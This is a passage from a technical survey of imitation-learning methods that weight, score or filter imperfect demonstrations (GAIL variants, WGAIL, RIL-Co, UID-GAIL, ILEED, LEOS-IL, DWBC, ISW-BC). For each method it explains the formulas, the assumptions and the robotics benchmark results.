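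The discriminators compare short sequences of pairs as well as single pairs. Cao and colleagues explain this with the example of a robot making a burger. Placing the bottom bun looks like placing any other ingredient when viewed on its own, but it always comes first.

In one experiment, the source was a simulated arm with seven working joints and the target was the same arm with two of them disabled. Some demonstrations were optimal and others had run out of time. GAIL, which does not weight demonstrations, succeeded in 42.8% of attempts, the full transfer method in 92.8%, and weighting with the true scores in 100%. Aligning the features alone gave 31.2%, which is worse than GAIL. In a harder setting with collisions and near misses, GAIL succeeded in 21.2% of attempts, transfer in 52.4%, and weighting with the true scores in 59.6%. The method also outperformed GAIL when Cao and colleagues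 transferred scores from a simulated arm to a real one that placed a cube on a shelf.

People don't have to label anything in the target environment, but the developer has to find a suitable source. Cao and colleagues assume that matching actions in matching states lead to matching next states. The source and target should also have similar proportions of good and bad behaviour, because the method aligns whole distributions. When they made the source mixture for Ant less like the target mixture, the average return fell gradually from 1,525 to 1,346.

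A high score doesn't guarantee that the target robot can perform the motion. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) treats feasibility separately from quality and estimates it from the state changes the robot experiences while it learns.

### A geometric rule in place of labels

In *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical for people to score every data point, and they consider scores for whole demonstrations or segments too coarse. For tasks in which a robot arm approaches an object, they instead use a rule to score the arm's movement by its angle from the straight line to the target. Movement directly towards the target scores near 1. The score falls as the angle grows, and beyond a threshold the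 movement counts as noise and scores 0.

CIQL feeds these scores into an existing algorithm, IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function instead of a discriminator. The Q-function estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and IQ-Learn derives both the reward and the policy from it. One version, CIQL-E, weights demonstrated pairs by r/α, as 2IWIL does, so a pair with a score of 0 has no effect. The other, CIQL-A, matches the whole mixture, as IC-GAIL does, and penalises such pairs.

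People gave the demonstrations by using a hand controller to steer a simulated arm towards an object and grasp it. Bu and colleagues collected 30 quick demonstrations, 30 slow ones and 30 failures, and trained on various combinations. With a threshold of 60°, deleting the noisy pairs raised IQ-Learn's average success rate by 26.8 percentage points, while CIQL-E raised it by 30.1 points and CIQL-A by 40.3. On all 90 demonstrations, the success rate was 64.2% with deletion and 90.3% with CIQL-A, so using the noisy pairs as examples to avoid worked better than deleting them.

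Penalising is riskier when the scores are wrong. A threshold of 10° classified some good movements as noise, which hurt CIQL-A in particular. Thresholds between 20° and 60° worked best. The rule also fits only tasks where a straight approach is right, and would give a low score to a sensible detour around an obstacle. In a block-stacking task, Bu and colleagues applied it only to the approach before grasping. CIQL-A doubled the success rate of that stage from 32.9% to 66.2%, but the whole task succeeded only 7.5% of the time, up from 1.5%.

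### Comparisons without a clear answer

People may find it easier to say which of two demonstrations is better than to score either one, but even this can be hard when the two are similar in quality. *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes only that an annotator recognises the better demonstration when one comes from an expert and the other does not. The better one goes into pool "plus" and the other into pool "minus". If both come from experts, or neither does, one goes into each pool at random.

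Both pools then contain a predictable mixture. If α is the experts' share of all demonstrations,

p₊ = (2α − α²) p_E + (1 − α)² p_N,
p₋ = α² p_E + (1 − α²) p_N,

where p_E and p_N are the frequencies of a pair in expert and non-expert behaviour. With α = 0.3, the plus pool is 51% expert and the minus pool 9%. Solving the two equations for expert behaviour gives

p_E = [(1 + α)/(2α)] p₊ − [(1 − α)/(2α)] p₋.

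The negative term can cause overfitting, so Cai and colleagues move it to the agent's side of the comparison, much as IC-GAIL does. Their algorithm, COMPILER, trains the agent so that a blend of its behaviour and the minus pool matches the plus pool. With α = 0.3, the agent's behaviour makes up 46% of the blend.

A second version, COMPILER-E, estimates α from the pools. The plus pool can be written as a mixture of the minus pool and pure expert behaviour, in which the minus pool's share is (1 − α)/(1 + α). Statistical methods can estimate the largest share of the plus pool that the minus pool could make up, but they tend to overestimate it, which makes the estimate of α slightly too low. Cai and colleagues could also have estimated the plus pool's share of the minus pool, but the resulting estimates of α were far too high when experts were rare.

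They tested both versions on four movement tasks, with expert shares from 10% to 50%. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, COMPILER had an average return of 1,109 with a 30% expert share. GAIL had 664 when trained on the plus pool and 1,150 when trained on expert data alone. T-REX, which learns a reward from rankings, had a negative return because its training ranked every demonstration in the plus pool above every one in the minus pool. CAIL came close to COMPILER or slightly surpassed it in some settings with many expert demonstrations, but it had quality labels for 5% of the demonstrations.

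As in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, no person labelled anything. Cai and colleagues filled the pools according to the formulas, using demonstrations whose origin they knew. COMPILER kept at least 96% of its performance when its value of α was off by up to 5%, but that doesn't show what happens when annotators choose the wrong demonstration. If annotators also had consistent preferences between equally poor demonstrations, such as always choosing the smoother of two failures, the failures in the two pools would differ and the subtraction would no longer remove them.

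In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduce the labeller's work further. They use the same mixture model but give each demonstrator a separate optimal share. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each pair, and the differences between demonstrators reveal two kinds of behaviour. The data alone can't show which kind is good, but an expert can identify it by answering a single question.

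### Noisy labels and biased labels

Averaging more labels reduces random error, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low, but it doesn't remove a bias that the labellers share. If they all tend to be generous towards mediocre actions, the average score for those actions will settle at a value that is too high.

Biased labels affect 2IWIL's weights when they change the ratios between scores. If every label is half of what it should be, the estimate of α also halves, and the weights r/α stay the same. But if a generous labeller gives 0.94 and 0.62 to two pairs whose true scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio of their weights shrinks from 4:1 to about 1.5:1, even though the labeller ranked them correctly.

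In *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence*, Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama (2020) measured the effect of such distortions on ordinary classification. They tested a method from *Binary Classification from Positive-Confidence Data* (2017) that trains a classifier using only positive examples with confidence scores. Earlier tests had found that the method tolerates random noise. Shinoda and colleagues instead raised every score to a fixed power, which distorts the scores but preserves their order. With a power of 0.3, which produces the generous scores in the example above, accuracy on two heavily overlapping classes was 60.7%, compared with 75.9% for a classifier trained on ordinary labels for both classes. When the classes hardly overlapped, the difference was less than two percentage points. Good and bad demonstrations are more like the overlapping classes, because they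 often share many actions.

Raising the scores to another power corrected the distortion and brought accuracy back up to 75.8%. Choosing that power required knowing in advance how many positive examples a good classifier would get wrong, though a guess that was off by half still gave at least 73%. Without such outside knowledge, it may be impossible even to detect a bias from the positive examples and their scores.

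The causes of bias they describe could easily affect the scoring of demonstrations. Annotators may know good behaviour well but have seen little bad behaviour, and people who rate their own drowsiness may understate it out of embarrassment. Operators who score their own demonstrations might be similarly lenient.

More concrete questions may produce more reliable labels. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), three annotators marked the moments when a demonstrator began to correct a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and their timings were consistent. These marks don't directly give the probabilities that 2IWIL needs, and annotators who agree may still share a bias. Any grading also takes time, and *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that an expert has to watch several demonstrations to judge their relative quality.

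## Scores learned without quality labels

The mixture model p = α p_opt + (1 − α) p_non describes the same data if the good and poor components are swapped and α is replaced with 1 − α. Methods without quality labels therefore need an assumption to tell the two apart, for example that good behaviour is more common or more consistent than poor behaviour.

### Weights from GAIL's own networks

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, compute weights from two networks that GAIL trains anyway, the discriminator and the agent's policy. Their method, WGAIL (weighted GAIL), gives each demonstrated pair the weight

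w(s,a) = [d(s,a)/(1 − d(s,a)) · π(a|s)]^(1/(β+1)),

where π is the agent's current policy and β is a positive constant. If d is 0.8 and the agent chooses the action with probability 0.5, then β = 1 gives a weight of √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.4. The weights enter GAIL's objective as they do in 2IWIL, but WGAIL recalculates them while the agent learns.

In GAIL, d/(1 − d) falls as the agent learns to reproduce a pair. Multiplying by π(a|s) is meant to cancel this effect, although it also lowers the weight of good actions that the agent rarely takes. The derivation has four steps, in which π_D is the overall policy of the demonstrators:

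1. The advantage A(s,a) is the extra reward that an action earns compared with the demonstrators' average in that state. Wang and colleagues look for a policy with a high expected advantage that stays close to π_D, and β sets the penalty for moving away. The solution multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to exp(A/β), so the ideal weight is w = exp(A/β).
2. The best discriminator separates the agent's pairs from the weighted demonstrations. If both visit the same states equally often, d/(1 − d) = w·π_D/π.
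3. Neither A nor π_D is available. Following earlier work on learning rewards with a discriminator, WGAIL sets A = log π_D(a|s), so that π_D = exp(A) = w^β.
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives d/(1 − d) = w^(β+1)/π, and solving for w gives the formula.

These steps involve several approximations. Step 1 measures the improvement on states that the demonstrators visited, although a better policy would visit others. Step 2 requires the agent to visit states similar to the demonstrators', so training begins with a warm-up in which every weight is 1. Step 2 also requires the best possible discriminator, but GAIL doesn't normally have one because it must keep the discriminator and the policy in balance. Early in training, however, the discriminator tends to overpower the policy. Wang and colleagues treat it as close to optimal during that period, so they stop estimating weights early.

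Step 3 replaces quality labels with how often the demonstrators choose each action. It equates an action's advantage with the logarithm of this frequency, so common actions count as good ones. If every approximation held exactly, the weight would be π_D^(1/β), which depends only on the frequency. In the cup example with β = 1, weighting squares the frequencies of the two actions, and the probability of waiting rises from 67% to 80%. Wang and colleagues prove that the reweighted policy is at least as good as the demonstrators, but their proof uses the true advantage instead of the logarithm of the frequency.

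The informal argument for learning scores without quality labels is that good demonstrations tend to resemble each other, while mistakes differ. This is plausible for random slips but less so for habits such as pausing before a grasp.

The experiments used policies saved at three points during reinforcement learning, the last of them optimal, and measured how far the trained agent ran. In the "Stage 2" data, half the pairs came from the worst checkpoint and half from the optimal one. With this data on Ant-v2, WGAIL reached 182.0, GAIL 113.6 and the optimal policy 177.9. Using 1/(1 − d) alone as the weight gave 155.9, so the policy term also helped. 2IWIL reached 130.1, though it was given only one coarse score per checkpoint. WGAIL did worse than GAIL on Walker2d with data from the two weaker checkpoints, reaching 5.3 compared with 6.7.

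When the three checkpoints supplied equal amounts of Ant data, their average weights were 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587, from worst to best. The optimal policy supplied only a third of the data, so the weights did not simply follow the majority. A well-trained policy probably repeats itself more than a half-trained one, which would fit the informal argument.

On Ant, both WGAIL and GAIL failed when 12.5% or less of the data were optimal. WGAIL did clearly better than GAIL at 25% and 50%, but not when all the data were optimal. It also scored slightly higher than GAIL in four of five Atari games, but both played poorly. In Pong, WGAIL scored −6.0 and GAIL −6.7, compared with 21.0 for the expert.

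Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, describe a general problem with estimating weights during imitation. The weights and the policy depend on each other, so training can become unstable and the estimates can fail. Their method cleans the demonstrations before imitation begins, but it needs a small set of optimal demonstrations to do so.

### The majority assumption

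Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, assume that more than half the state-action pairs come from the expert. Their method, RIL-Co, trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from an equal mix of the agent's behaviour and poor demonstrations.

To see why this works, suppose that the agent's behaviour is a mixture of expert and non-expert behaviour, with an expert share κ that grows from about 0 to 1 during training. Expert behaviour then makes up a share α of the demonstrations and κ/2 of the blend, and the two datasets differ only in these proportions. While α is larger than κ/2, expert behaviour is more common in the demonstrations, so the classifier that best separates the two datasets also best separates expert from non-expert behaviour. Since κ can't exceed 1, this holds throughout training if α > 0.5.

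GAIL compares the demonstrations with the agent's behaviour alone, so the condition becomes α > κ. With α = 0.6, the condition fails once more than 60% of the agent's behaviour is expert-like. Poor behaviour is then more common in the demonstrations than in the agent's behaviour, and the discriminator rewards it. RIL-Co can fail in the same way if experts are a minority. With α = 0.4, it rewards poor behaviour over expert behaviour once κ passes 0.8. A blend with more poor demonstrations would work with a smaller α, but would depend more on identifying those demonstrations correctly.

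The two classification problems are equivalent only if the loss is *symmetric*, meaning that ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) is the same constant for every classifier output g. Behaviour common to both datasets then adds only a constant to the average loss. Like the hinge loss, symmetric losses are not proper, so RIL-Co's classifier can supply a reward for the agent but not a density ratio.

The blend requires poor demonstrations, but nobody has labelled them, so the classifier has to find them itself. This is called pseudo-labelling, and it can make a classifier more confident in its mistakes because the classifier trains on its own guesses. RIL-Co therefore splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a classifier on each. Each classifier selects the pairs in its own half that look least like expert behaviour, and the other classifier trains on them as examples of poor behaviour.

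Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four simulated movement tasks, with 10,000 expert pairs and up to 7,500 pairs from five weaker checkpoints. RIL-Co did best when poor pairs made up 20% or more of the data, but GAIL tended to do better with clean data, perhaps because RIL-Co's pseudo-labels introduced errors. Replacing the symmetric loss with an ordinary one, or using a single classifier, made the results worse. Expert pairs were the majority in every dataset, so these experiments don't show how the method performs without an expert majority.

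### The agent as an example of poor behaviour

An untrained agent performs badly, so its behaviour can serve as labelled examples of poor data. Wang, Du and Xu (2023) use this in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, UID-GAIL, adapts positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known examples of one class and on unlabelled data that may contain both classes. In UID-GAIL, the agent's own state-action pairs are the known examples, and the demonstrations are the unlabelled data.

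The method assumes that a fraction m of the demonstrations resembles what the agent currently does. The discriminator should count this part as agent-like and only the remainder as worth imitating, so it maximises

min{0, E_demo[log d] − m E_π[log d]} + m E_π[log(1 − d)].

The subtraction removes the agent-like part from the positive examples. The remainder can't exceed 0 in theory, but it can in a finite sample, and taking the minimum with 0 corrects for that.

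Suppose half the demonstrations are good, m is 0.5, and only 10% of the agent's behaviour is good. With an ideal discriminator, UID-GAIL gives good pairs a reward of 2.30 and poor pairs 0.11. GAIL would give them 1.79 and 0.44, so UID-GAIL pushes the agent away from poor behaviour more strongly. When half the agent's behaviour is good, both kinds of pair get 0.69. If 90% were good, poor pairs would get 2.30 and good pairs 0.11.

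In theory, the agent learns from the better demonstrations first but ends up imitating the whole mixture, as Wang and colleagues prove. They call this self-paced learning, and they observed that the discriminator gradually stopped favouring optimal demonstrations during training. The theory explains an early advantage over GAIL but not a better final policy. Yet UID-GAIL ended training with better results than GAIL on three movement tasks, each tested with two kinds of poor data, and four of the six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Perhaps training ended before the agent came to imitate the whole mixture.

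Another experiment reduced the share of optimal data on Ant from 50% to about 17%. WGAIL did best at 50% but fell to about GAIL's level when less than 25% of the data was optimal, while UID-GAIL remained ahead of GAIL. Most settings worked best with m = 0.7, and results did not depend heavily on the exact value.

The same experiment included BCND, a form of behaviour cloning that weights each action by the probability that an already trained policy assigns to it. BCND relies on most of the data being good. It beat ordinary behaviour cloning when half the data were optimal but did worse when less than a quarter were. The purification study by Wang and colleagues found a similar failure with human demonstrations of moving a nut towards a peg. Only two of the ten recordings counted as good, and BCND succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 76% for ordinary behaviour cloning.

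UID-GAIL also had one small test on human data, using ten recordings of a nut-assembly task, three of which had rewards high enough to count as optimal. It performed best of the five methods tested.

### Models of the demonstrators' skill

A dataset often records who gave each demonstration, even when nobody knows how skilled those people were. Two methods use these identities to model skill without an adversarial classifier.

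*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every demonstrator intends to take the optimal action but executes a noisy version of it. It estimates each demonstrator's noise level together with a reward function, then uses reinforcement learning on that reward to train the policy. In the later RIL-Co experiments, VILD did well on Ant when the poor data were expert actions with added Gaussian noise, which matches its assumption. It performed poorly when the poor data came from weaker checkpoints, even with a noise rate of 10%. A weak policy may repeat the same bad action every time, and VILD would score that consistency as skill.

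Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let a person's skill vary from one state to another. With n possible actions, their method, ILEED, models the policy of demonstrator i as

π_i(a|s) = e_i(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − e_i(s))/n,

where π* is the optimal policy and e_i(s), between 0 and 1, is the person's expertise in that state. With four actions and an expertise of 0.6, someone who should always choose the first action does so 70% of the time and chooses each of the others 10% of the time. For continuous actions, lower expertise means a wider spread around the optimal ones.

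ILEED fits the policy and the expertise levels together by maximising the probability of the recorded actions, which also produces quality weights. In the gradient for the policy, each state-action pair counts in proportion to e π/(e π + (1 − e)/n), where e is the demonstrator's expertise, π is the learned policy's current probability for the action, and n is the number of possible actions. This weight is the estimated probability that the action came from skill rather than chance. With four actions and a π of 0.5, the weight is 0.75 for a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.6 and 0.33 for one with an expertise of 0.2.

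Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on real human data. In one task, six operators of varying skill had guided a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven subsets of the data, ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of attempts, compared with 61.6% for BC-RNN, a form of behaviour cloning with a memory of recent steps. The improvement was larger with data from only the two weakest operators (46.7% against 39.3%), but with data from all six, both methods reached 78.0%. These figures are averages of three training runs.

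For chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of online players in the same order as their ratings, although the estimates for the top two groups were almost identical. In a simulated test of skill that varies between tasks, each of three demonstrators had mastered one task and acted correctly only 10% of the time in the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and earned an average reward of 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the best demonstrator.

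Like VILD, ILEED models mistakes as random, so if several demonstrators make the same wrong turn at a junction, their agreement counts as evidence that the turn is right.

### Identifying the demonstrator to find the quality

Pan and colleagues also use demonstrators' identities but allow for systematic mistakes. Their method, LEOS-IL (latent expertise and optimality scoring), models each demonstrator as mixing the same good policy with the same poor one. Demonstrator i's *expertise level*, α_i, is the share of the good policy in that mix.

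Let f(s,a) be a pair's optimality score, which is the probability that the pair is good in a dataset with equal amounts of good and poor behaviour. If demonstrator i supplies a share μ_i of all the data, the probability that a given pair came from this person is

P(i|s,a) = μ_i[α_i f + (1 − α_i)(1 − f)] / Σ_j μ_j[α_j f + (1 − α_j)(1 − f)].

With two demonstrators who supply equal amounts of data and have expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1, a pair with f = 1 has a 90% chance of coming from the first. At f = 0.75 the chance is 70%, and at f = 0.5 it is 50%. LEOS-IL uses this relationship in reverse. It learns to guess who produced each pair and infers the optimality score from the guess:

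1. Choose random expertise levels between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the scorer f so that the formula predicts the right demonstrator for each pair.
3. Set each α_i to the share of demonstrator i's pairs with a score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the expertise levels end up almost equal, start again with new random values.

The restart in step 4 is there in case the scorer stops distinguishing the demonstrators. Restarting can't help if their true levels are equal, because their identities then carry no information about quality. The model also needs some pairs that are almost certainly good and others that are almost certainly poor.

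### Why scores can come out inverted

Replacing every α_i with 1 − α_i and every f with 1 − f leaves the formula for P(i|s,a) unchanged, because the two terms in each bracket swap. In the example, the data fit a first demonstrator who is 90% good and whose typical pairs are good just as well as one who is 10% good and whose typical pairs are poor. The random starting values determine which version the training finds, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't show which is correct.

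Pan and colleagues find out whether the learned scores are reversed by asking an expert to check the predicted labels of a few pairs. If most are wrong, the method replaces all scores f with 1 − f and all expertise levels α_i with 1 − α_i. One check is enough when the scorer separates the two kinds of behaviour almost perfectly. If it sorts only 90% of pairs correctly, one check on a random pair gives the wrong direction 10% of the time, while the majority of five checks is wrong less than 1% of the time. On Ant, the agent's return was higher with five checks than with one, at 6,085 versus 5,434 when expertise levels ranged widely and 5,932 versus 5,810 when all of them were low.

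The other methods in this section assume whether high or low scores mark good data. If the assumption is false, for instance because most of the data is poor, they may give better scores to the wrong behaviour, and nothing in training will reveal the error.

### Refining the scores during practice

So far the scorer has been trained only on demonstrations, but a learning agent will reach other states. In the second stage of LEOS-IL, the agent trains with the reward −log(1 − f), and the scorer continues to train alongside it. The scorer is still trained to predict the demonstrators, but it is also penalised for giving the agent's pairs high scores. An additional loss trains it on blends of the agent's pairs and presumed good demonstrations, so that its scores change smoothly between the two. In every round, the highest-scoring fraction k of the demonstrations becomes the new set of presumed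 good pairs, a step Pan and colleagues call relabelling.

Relabelling has to stop in time because the agent eventually behaves well, but the penalty still treats its behaviour as poor, which makes the scorer less reliable. LEOS-IL therefore freezes the set of presumed good pairs once that set hardly changes. Without the freeze, the return on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130.

Pan and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, each with six simulated demonstrators who supplied 5,000 pairs each. Expertise levels ranged from 10% to 90% in one and from 5% to 15% in the other. The good pairs came from a fully trained policy and the poor ones from an early checkpoint. The average returns were as follows, with GAIL trained only on the truly good pairs for comparison:

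| Task | Expertise | GAIL | RIL-Co | WGAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10–90% | 1,387 | 102 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant | 5–15% | 1,440 | 2 | 972 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 10–90% | 3,036 | 1,632 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| HalfCheetah | 5–15% | 3,163 | 964 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 10–90% | 77 | 29 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Swimmer | 5–15% | 37 | 45 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
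| Walker2d | 10–90% | 949 | 1,187 | 665 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Walker2d | 5–15% | 738 | 1,140 | 704 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The differences are large, but the comparison is not a fair test of RIL-Co. That method assumes that most of the data are good, and at most half were. ILEED was also at a disadvantage, because the mistakes came from a real policy and weren't random. Its return on Ant in the wide-range test was 1,428, only slightly above behaviour cloning at 1,342. By contrast, the data matched LEOS-IL's own model exactly.

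In the wide-range test, the first stage estimated the expertise levels almost perfectly and labelled more than 99.9% of pairs correctly. It did worse when all the demonstrators were poor. On Ant, it found nearly all of the 3,000 good pairs but also labelled about 2,900 poor ones as good. Its *precision*, the share of pairs labelled good that really are good, was only 52%. One likely reason is that a cutoff score of 0.5 suits equal amounts of good and poor data, but only a tenth of these pairs were good.

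Relabelling raised precision to 98% on Ant, from 74% to 99.9% on HalfCheetah, from 79% to 88% on Swimmer, and from 43% to 92% on Walker2d. Without relabelling, the return on Ant in the low-expertise test was 3,316 instead of 5,932.

However, part of the rise in precision depends on information that a developer wouldn't have. Pan and colleagues set k to the true share of good pairs, so relabelling on Ant selected exactly 3,000 pairs instead of the 5,900 from the first stage. A developer might instead use the first stage's estimates of expertise, which averaged about 20% on Ant, where the true figure was 10%. With k at 20%, the return fell to 1,756, not far above GAIL's 1,440. Setting k too low is much safer, since 5% gave a return of 5,888.

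### What each method assumes

| Method | What replaces quality labels | Main assumption | Uses demonstrators' identities | Agent must practise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAIL | The discriminator's output and the agent's policy | Good actions recur more consistently than mistakes | No | Yes |
| RIL-Co | Pseudo-labels from two classifiers | More than half the pairs are good | No | Yes |
| UID-GAIL | The agent's own behaviour | Poor demonstrations resemble the agent early in training | No | Yes |
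| VILD | Each demonstrator's estimated noise | Mistakes are noise around the right action | Yes | Yes |
| ILEED | Each demonstrator's estimated expertise | Mistakes are close to random | Yes | No |
| LEOS-IL | Differences between demonstrators, and one to five expert answers | Everyone mixes the same good and poor behaviour in different proportions | Yes | Yes |

None of the methods in the table would detect a mistake that all demonstrators make equally often. If all ten operators in the cup example waited two seconds at the handle, the wait would be common and consistent, and it wouldn't help identify the operator. Detecting it would require information from outside the dataset, such as a few demonstrations by someone who doesn't hesitate.

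## Scoring a large mixed dataset against a small trusted one

If all ten operators in the cup example pause at the handle, the developer might find an eleventh who doesn't and record three demonstrations. These are the trusted set, and the older recordings are the mixed set. Suppose the robot can't practise and nobody can answer further questions, so the policy must be learned from these two datasets alone. This *offline* setting is common where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine and industrial control. Cloning only the three new demonstrations leaves the policy without guidance in most states, while cloning all the recordings teaches it to pause at the handle.

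According to *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2023), the trusted set typically has only 0.1% to 0.4% as many pairs as the mixed set, so a developer can pick it out by hand or ask an expert for a little extra data. A developer may need more than one trusted set if demonstrations of safe behaviour and of high performance come from different experts, as in the tasks *DexDICE* (2026) addresses.

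### Good pairs with the wrong label

The discriminator learns to output 1 for trusted pairs and 0 for mixed ones. These labels correctly record where each pair came from, but they are wrong about the quality of every good pair in the mixed set. A network that memorises a small trusted set will therefore reject the good behaviour in the mixed set.

Positive-unlabelled learning corrects the loss instead of the labels. Let α again be the optimal share of the mixed set. If every mixed pair had a correct quality label, the average loss would be

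α E_good[−log d] + (1 − α) E_poor[−log(1 − d)].

The trusted set can stand in for the good pairs in the first term. Nobody has a separate sample of poor pairs, but the mixed set is a blend of both kinds, so subtracting the good part leaves the poor part:

(1 − α) E_poor[−log(1 − d)] = E_mixed[−log(1 − d)] − α E_trusted[−log(1 − d)].

The complete loss is therefore

α E_trusted[−log d] + E_mixed[−log(1 − d)] − α E_trusted[−log(1 − d)].

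If the mixed dataset has 1,000 pairs and α is 0.3, the middle term penalises high scores on all 1,000, and the last term cancels the penalty for the 300 that should resemble the trusted set.

Minimising this loss for each pair separately gives d = α p_E/p_M, which is the confidence score in Wu and colleagues' mixture model. The output now estimates the probability that a mixed pair is good, so the importance weight is d/α instead of d/(1 − d). With α = 0.25, the ideal scores of pairs A and B from the earlier table are 1 and 0.025, which again give weights of 4 and 0.1.

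The developer must supply α. If the value is too high, α p_E exceeds p_M for some pairs, and the loss falls without limit as their scores approach 1. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) uses a non-negative version of the loss, which keeps the estimated loss on poor data from falling below zero. It applies this correction to GAIL, where the unlabelled data come from the agent. As the agent improves, more of its behaviour resembles the expert's, so treating all of it as bad makes less sense. This version still assumes that every demonstration is good, and Wang and colleagues point out that PU-GAIL, a method of the same kind, therefore fails when the demonstrations are imperfect.

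Another approach first looks for reliable bad examples. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) trains one discriminator to find "safe" negatives in the mixed data, then trains a second to separate those negatives from the trusted examples. The results did not depend strongly on the assumed α.

### DWBC

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, combined the positive-unlabelled loss with weighted behaviour cloning. Their method, DWBC (discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning), trains the discriminator and the policy together:

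1. Draw a batch of pairs from both datasets.
2. Compute log π(a|s), the log-probability that the current policy gives to each recorded action.
3. Let the discriminator score each pair from the state, the action and this log-probability.
4. Update the policy by weighted cloning, using weights based on the scores.
5. After every 100 policy updates, update the discriminator with the positive-unlabelled loss.

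The extra input in step 3 is meant to help when the two datasets cover different parts of the task. Suppose the trusted recordings show only the grasp, while the mixed ones also show the approach to the cup. Every approach, good or bad, then looks unlike the trusted data. A partly trained policy may already give higher probabilities to the good approaches, and the log-probability passes this information to the discriminator. But a policy that has learned bad actions also gives them high probabilities, so the two networks can reinforce each other's mistakes.

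For the weights, Xu and colleagues borrow from adversarial training. The policy tries to increase the discriminator's loss, which should make the discriminator more robust. The exact condition for this depends on how the score responds to log π, which is unknown, so they drop that factor. The policy then minimises

E_trusted[(c − α̂/(d(1 − d))) · (−log π(a|s))] + E_mixed[1/(1 − d) · (−log π(a|s))],

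where α̂ is the assumed optimal share and c sets the basic weight of the trusted data. All the experiments used c = 7.5 and α̂ = 0.5, with scores clipped to between 0.1 and 0.9. This gives the following weights:

| Score d | Weight of a trusted pair | Weight of a mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 |

A mixed pair therefore always keeps some influence, and the best mixed pairs count only nine times as much as the worst. With density ratios, the weights of pairs A and B would differ by a factor of 40.

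Apart from c, the weights come from the slope of the discriminator's loss, which is zero at the minimum. If the discriminator reached that minimum exactly and its scores weren't clipped, the corrections on the two datasets would cancel, leaving only the cloning of trusted behaviour. The mixed data therefore affect the policy only because the scores are clipped or imperfect, and the derivation doesn't cover either effect.

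Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on simulated robots with data from D4RL, a public collection of datasets. They rated each trained policy on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. In 24 of the tests, the mixed set had a few expert demonstrations among about 1,000 poor ones, and DWBC came first or tied for first in 21 of them. On a running robot with seven trusted demonstrations, DWBC scored 43.9, compared with 24.8 for cloning the trusted set alone and 2.2 for cloning the mixed set. With ten trusted demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, the scores were 93.4, 40.5 and 13.2, in the same order.

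In the other 12 tests, the mixed data covered many levels of quality, and the trusted set came from the best 5% of recordings. DWBC came first in only five. ORIL, a slower method that turns a discriminator into a reward and runs reinforcement learning on the recorded data, came first in four.

The assumed share of 0.5 was far too high for the first group of tests. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, the expert's share of the mixed pairs ranged from about 0.3% to 31%. With α̂ = 0.5, the ideal score reaches the upper limit for any pair with a density ratio above 1.8, so the discriminator sorts pairs roughly into good and bad rather than grading them. This rough sorting often worked well enough, but not when trusted data were extremely scarce. With one trusted demonstration and about a million mixed pairs, DWBC scored 3.4 on the running robot.

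Training took 1 hour 44 minutes, twice as long as ordinary behaviour cloning but a fifth as long as ORIL. Because the discriminator takes a policy's log-probabilities as an input, Xu and colleagues could also use it to compare finished policies without running them. They fed it each candidate's log-probabilities for the trusted state-action pairs and averaged the scores. In tests with nine candidates in each of three environments, the averages ranked almost every pair of policies correctly.

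### ISW-BC

ISW-BC, the importance-weighted method introduced earlier, uses the density ratio directly. Its steps are simpler than DWBC's:

1. Pool the trusted and mixed sets.
2. Train a discriminator to separate the trusted set from the pool.
3. Give each pair in the pool the weight d/(1 − d).
4. Clone the pool with these weights, ignoring any pair whose weight is below a threshold δ.

Li and colleagues use an extreme example to show that pooling without weights can leave the lasting gap described earlier. In every state, only one action earns a point. The expert always takes that action, and the other demonstrator never does. If the expert supplied 10% of the pooled data, the cloned policy takes the right action about 10% of the time.

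Cloning the trusted set alone avoids this problem but leaves little data to learn from. Its error bound is proportional to |S|H²/N_E, where |S| is the number of possible states, H the length of the task and N_E the number of trusted demonstrations. The bound for ISW-BC replaces N_E with N_E + N_S/μ, so each of the N_S supplementary demonstrations counts as 1/μ of a trusted one, the reduced value explained earlier.

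The guarantee requires μ, the largest density ratio over the expert's state-action pairs, to be finite. The supplementary demonstrators must therefore have some chance of visiting each state the expert visits and taking the expert's action there.

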